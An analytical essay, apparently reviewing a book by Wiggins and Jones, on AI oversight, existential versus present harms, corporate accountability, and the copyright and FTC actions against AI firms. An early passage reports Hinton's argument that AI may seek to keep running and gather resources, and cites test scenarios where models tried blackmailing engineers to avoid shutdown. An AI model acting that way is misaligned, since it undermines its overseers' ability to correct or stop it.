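Two of Wiggins's four verbs, "draft" and "create", describe people's role less well when software does part of the writing. People still decide what to deploy and are responsible for maintaining it, but how much control this gives them depends on how well they can check the work. If an engineer had just enough time to read all the code she was responsible for, and AI tools then produced ten times as much without giving her more time, she could read only a tenth of it. She would have to rely on automated tests or other models for the rest.

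Wiggins does not return to this argument in his later interviews. The Center for Science and Society's *Mapping AI* (2026) advertised his talk at Columbia on 4 February 2026 as a primer on what AI is, whether it is sentient and how much of the excitement is hype, but the announcement does not include his answers.

Even if people did all the work themselves, the argument would have a gap, because people can make something they cannot control. On Future Hindsight, Wiggins himself said that the builders of complicated neural networks have "very little understanding of how the prediction was made". A speaker in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* makes a related objection. Humans started with nothing and worked their own way up to nuclear bombs, and the speaker thinks AI companies are dangerously trying to automate this general ability. If they succeed,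 the fact that people wrote the first version will not help much.

Hinton's own argument is that a system is more likely to achieve any goal if it keeps running and has more resources, so it may seek both even though no programmer asked it to. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of one of his later talks, reports that he cited models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Those models were in fictional scenarios that researchers had set up as tests. The tests are evidence that models can behave this way, but not that one could succeed outside a test.

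A good reply on Wiggins's side is that a model on its own can only produce output. It needs electricity, computers, money and access to other systems, all of which people can withhold. The abstract for the Dartmouth Engineering lecture *How to Think about AI and Existential Risk* lists confusing AI models with AI systems among the fallacies behind alarmist conclusions. The reply works as long as the people in charge are willing to withhold access. But companies make money by giving their models more to do, and Wiggins worries that nobody can restrain these companies. On his own account of power, then, people could lose control of AI gradually, through a series of ordinary business decisions.

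### Catastrophe and present harms

According to Digital Watch, Hinton puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome within 20 years at 20 per cent. Wiggins could accept that number and still call the outcome unlikely, so they may disagree less about the odds than about how much attention a one-in-five chance deserves.

*Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people discuss risk in public, criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. The article applies a basic principle of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. By this standard, a catastrophe that is "unlikely in our lifetime" can still deserve attention now.

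Nobody knows how to arrive at the one-in-a-thousand figure. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but no species has ever lost control to its own machines. According to the Dartmouth abstract, people must take existential risk seriously, but speculation dominates the debate and some of it misapplies probability. Present harms are easier to study because researchers can, for example, compare how a lending algorithm treats different groups and then check whether a correction worked. But somebody has to look for these harms, since, as Wiggins said on SuperDataScience, they often show up only in careful statistics.

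Jones feared talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from these harms. Others had the same worry before ChatGPT came out. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, one academic said that stories about superintelligence are easy to discuss because they are vivid, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its possible benefits. Overall, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential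 risk. Headlines about catastrophic risk made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide between subjects. But Jones was making a slightly different point, about whose work gets cited and discussed in public. Front-page space and parliamentary hearing days are limited, so the subjects may compete there, even if not in readers' minds. Testing this would require tracking coverage, hearings or research money over time.

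The book's last chapter raises another concern, quoting an article that calls on people to resist "apocalypse-saturated" talk about AI because such talk teaches them to feel helpless. When Atmos's interviewer read him the passage, Wiggins said it made his point better than he had. People can remain as worried about unfair algorithms as before but give up on doing anything about them. To test for that, researchers would have to ask participants whether they thought they could change anything, or watch whether they tried.

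Some researchers already discuss both dangers together, as Jones hoped. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) asked an audience of people who build and study these models to weigh the harm the models do today along with the harm they might eventually do. The dangers also overlap in practice. If a government agency cannot explain why its software refused someone a benefit, or cannot reverse the decision, it has already lost some control over a system that people designed and chose to use.

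## Who can hold AI companies to account

The laws that Congress passed in the 1970s to check the government's power over data still protect people's records and let the public see some of what federal agencies do. That power has since "flipped" to companies, Wiggins said on SuperDataScience in 2023, but the checks have not been extended to them.

Wiggins thinks people use the word "ethics" to make up for how little regulation there is of corporate power. It has become a "luggage term" into which people put everything they hope or fear companies will do, so a company can define ethics to suit itself. He told Hendrix that the book's chapter on ethics opens with a lawyer who wants to strangle ethics whenever she hears about it from a technology company.

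Wiggins overstates the legal gap a little. On Future Hindsight he said there was "no corresponding check or balance" on companies. But companies have to obey copyright law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023, however, Americans had no federal law like the Privacy Act of 1974 that applied to companies. That act lets people see and correct the files that federal agencies keep on them.

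### Principles and review inside companies

Wiggins would like companies to borrow from the rules for research on human subjects, which came out of a scandal. For forty years, researchers working for the US government watched syphilis progress in Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. They hid from the men that a treatment existed and tried to keep them out of the draft, because the army would have treated them. Wiggins told Hendrix that the experiment was deeply racist and had no scientific value. Newspapers exposed it in 1972, the government shut it down, and Congress set up a commission to make sure nothing like it happened again.

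The commission's Belmont Report of 1978 is based on three principles. Respect for persons includes letting people make their own informed choices. Beneficence means weighing benefits against harms, and justice includes treating people fairly.

Researchers could not ignore these principles. A university that wants federal money for a study of human beings generally needs approval from an institutional review board. Jones told Hendrix that many scientists find the process "arduous and annoying", but that it gives the ethics its force. The government could insist on review because it was paying for the research. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so the government would probably need a new law to require the same of them.

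Wiggins would keep the principles and let each company design its own process. One company might put a single person in charge, another might appoint a group, and a third might require an ethical audit before every launch. He prefers principles to a checklist because principles often conflict, and someone has to balance them in each case.

Wiggins had worked out some changes to the principles by 2019. Spencer (2019), in *Data Ethics*, describes a seminar Wiggins gave at Berkeley that year, in which he called informed consent "a murky concept" when people get free services in exchange for being spied on. He suggested also asking whether users have a real chance to decide what happens to their data. For justice, he suggested asking whether you would be happy to be in the position of anyone involved. A ride-hailing algorithm would fail that test if it pleased passengers and the company but left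 drivers unable to earn a living.

Wiggins pointed out on SuperDataScience that companies also have an advantage over researchers and toolmakers, because they can watch what their software does to users, change it, or shut it off, whereas nobody can easily recall a hammer. This is true of a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, which is much harder for the developer to monitor, change, or shut off.

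Wiggins suggested on Profisee's podcast that, besides tracking the share of models reviewed, companies could count the share of working hours they spend on ethical review or the number of people who have passed ethics training. These numbers measure effort, so a company that reviewed all 100 of its models would score 100 per cent on the first whether it approved them all or stopped ten. Publishing how many models the reviewers changed or stopped would be more useful, though a low number could mean either good models or timid reviewers.

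Someone still has to make the company do all this. In May 2023 Wiggins worried about what he called the "decimation" of AI ethics teams at major technology companies. Two months later he conceded on SuperDataScience that "these things are set by leadership". A chief executive can abolish a review board that a predecessor created. A university president has much less freedom to abolish one, because the requirement to have it comes from outside the university.

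Wiggins hoped that data scientists would push back. He told his audience that companies could not easily replace them and that losing them hurt, and he quoted a remark that "there was a war for talent and talent won". But this depends on the job market, because employees who cannot easily find another job are less likely to leave over ethics. In October 2024 he said on Alation's podcast that companies might avoid hiring software engineers just because managers and investors did not know what AI would do to the work.

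### The three-player game

If companies won't restrain themselves, others have to. Wiggins describes an unstable three-player game among corporate power, state power and people power. In the slides for his 2024 lecture, he says he adapted the idea from William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist who wrote about a game among markets, speculators and the state.

| Who acts | On companies | On the state | On people |
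|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | compete with one another or cut one another off | lobby officials | influence what people accept as normal |
| The state | regulates them and creates the markets they compete in | cities and states act where Congress does not | protects people, or watches them |
| People | withhold money, data or labour; blow the whistle | vote and campaign | change one another's norms |

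The players can also form alliances. Jones said on Future Hindsight that civil rights leaders had sometimes joined with companies to check the government or other companies. Allies may have to work with partners they find distasteful, he said, but nobody would get anything done if they had to share all their values.

Spencer's report includes a case that involves all three players. Netflix released film ratings without subscribers' names, and two researchers identified some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Netflix cancelled its next recommendation contest in 2010, after a privacy lawsuit. The researchers could not stop the company, but their work showed what was wrong with releasing such data, and the courts gave people a way to act on it.

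Wiggins finds the game's instability hopeful because nobody has won yet. That is a good reason to try to hold companies to account, but not much reason to expect success, since an unstable game can also get worse. For example, companies promoted their ethics teams, then began to disband them a few years later.

Wiggins's version also leaves out Janeway's speculators. Presumably investors now count as part of corporate power, but their aims may differ from those of the companies they fund. When Wiggins brought up the $6 billion funding round in the October 2024 interview, his host added that the company was burning through about $5 billion. Investors could restrain a company like that sooner than most regulators, by refusing to give it more money.

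### Norms, laws, markets and architecture

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig names four forces that shape what people and companies do: norms, laws, markets and architecture, which includes technology. For example, when a website tracks its readers, they may consider this unacceptable, a law may require their consent, they may be willing to pay for a version without tracking, and their browser may block the tracking.

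Wiggins says the forces move at different speeds. On Future Hindsight he ranked technology fastest, with markets close behind, then norms, then laws. On Profisee's podcast he put norms ahead of markets, but kept technology first and law last. He enjoyed watching norms change in universities after ChatGPT came out. Some people wanted to ban it immediately, and then others began asking how to help students use it wisely.

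His own account of Section 230 complicates this order. The provision, 26 words in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, means that internet companies are mostly not responsible for what their users post. Companies could therefore fill their sites with users' posts without checking them all. To attract as many users as possible, they made the sites free and sold advertising. Soon there were far more posts than anyone could read, so they needed machine learning to choose what to show each person. Congress passed the law eight years before Facebook existed. Lawmakers may respond slowly to a new technology, but existing laws help determine which technologies are worth building.

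Jones agrees that technology moves faster than the law but denies that it dictates the law. He thinks people look too much to Congress and the European Union. In May 2023 he said much of the most important advocacy was happening in cities and states, especially over facial recognition, which people quickly come to see as normal once a city has introduced it. He also suggested starting smaller, for instance by asking what a school's new software will require of the people who have to use it.

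The United States regulates finance, publishing and other sectors separately, whereas European rules, Wiggins said, apply to a technology across all of them. The difference matters a lot for general-purpose AI. If a bank, a hospital and a newspaper all use the same model, American regulators may check the bank's loans and the hospital's records, but perhaps nobody is responsible for checking the model itself. A European-style law can place duties on the developer, though a rule broad enough to cover all three uses may not suit any of them well. Wiggins told Hendrix that some American states were already adopting rules like the GDPR, Europe's data protection law.

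Among the market remedies, Wiggins favours subscriptions over advertising. A site that depends on advertising earns more the longer people look at it, so it uses algorithms to keep them there. It also has to persuade marketers that its ads work, which is easier with detailed data about its users. Wiggins said people who insist that information must be free are in effect consenting to surveillance. He has acknowledged a bias, since the New York Times, which employed him until 2026, makes much of its money from subscriptions. He recalled that plenty of smart people thought the paper's paywall was ridiculous when it started in 2011.

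The paywall worked for the Times, but Wiggins said on SuperDataScience that it was unclear what would work for local newspapers. Subscriptions also don't change where a company gets its data. OpenAI was already selling ChatGPT subscriptions in 2023, when the Times sued it for copying articles.

### Copyright in training data

Wiggins discussed copyright on CDO Matters about a week after the book came out in March 2023. He expected the law to take a while to catch up and would not predict the outcome. He doubted that publishers could win a political fight, because they did not have "a big lobby behind them the way tech does". He thought Getty Images, the picture agency, had a much easier case, because its watermark was visible in some AI-generated pictures. Copying is harder to see in text, and even plagiarism detectors usually rely on statistics.

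The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The companies argue that training on articles is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Judges weigh four things: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. OpenAI's supporters emphasise purpose, saying that developers analyse the articles to build something new. Publishers have a stronger argument on market effect, since someone who gets the news from a chatbot may not need to read the article.

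OpenAI's own documents support the publishers on this point. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". Other documents concern access to paywalled articles. According to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026), the material could lead to more lawsuits and help publishers negotiate licences.

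The judge had still not ruled on fair use at the start of November 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued OpenAI, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The news organisations say the case covers 10.8 million works. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages would come to $8.1 billion, though the court may well count far fewer works.

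Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has sided with the technology companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability. OpenAI published excerpts from this brief and 19 others on its side, and did not mention any that supported the publishers. The list still makes it hard to think of the people as a single player, because it includes library associations, the American Council of the Blind and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably breaks the law when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers.

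Authors have already won money from Anthropic. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two others sued the company in 2024 over the books it used to train its chatbot, Claude. On 20 July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, rejecting arguments that it was too small. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement in an American copyright case. It pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

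The settlement does not mean that AI companies have to pay for training. In 2025 an earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. On his reasoning, a company that bought every book it trained on would owe the authors nothing for the training. The judge in the Times case doesn't have to follow his ruling.

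Wiggins was right that the law would be slow, and the government's brief supports his doubts about publishers' political strength. But the authors who sued Anthropic did not need a lobby because they used existing copyright law, and Wiggins had not considered how much they might gain that way. He also expected copying to be harder to contest in text than in pictures, yet the largest settlement so far is for text. The authors' strongest argument was about where Anthropic got the books, so they did not have to find copied sentences in Claude's answers.

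Wiggins made these comments before his employer sued, but he was hardly neutral in a dispute between publishers and technology companies. When he appeared on Alation's podcast ten months after the lawsuit began, he did not mention it.

### The FTC, and whether the framework predicts anything

The FTC is a second test of whether the state has become a stronger player. In October, CBS News reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

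The subpoena is a real check, because an internal ethics team cannot compel its own chief executive to testify. But a subpoena does not establish that a company did anything wrong, and the FTC is using powers it already had. In the same autumn, one part of the federal government was investigating OpenAI while another was supporting it in court, so it is hard to say whether "the state" as a whole has become stronger.

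Wiggins was already using the three-player game in 2019, before ChatGPT, according to Spencer's report. He pointed then to renewed government interest in consumer protection and antitrust, and to employees organising inside technology companies. But the framework would fit almost any result. If the Times wins, he can say that a court restrained corporate power, and if OpenAI wins, that corporate power prevailed. He calls the game unpredictable, so it would be unfair to fault him for not predicting these events, but they cannot count as evidence for the framework either.

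His claim about speed is easier to test, because it would be wrong if lawmakers regularly put effective rules in place before a new technology spread. Copyright fits the claim so far. People have used ChatGPT for four years, and the judge in the Times case has not yet decided whether OpenAI could lawfully train it on the paper's articles.

To predict more than delay, Wiggins would have to say in advance when each player is likely to win. People may do better when they can use an existing law than when they need a new one. The Anthropic settlement and the FTC inquiry suggested this idea, so they cannot also test it. A harm that no existing law covers would be a better test, because people would first have to persuade legislators to act.
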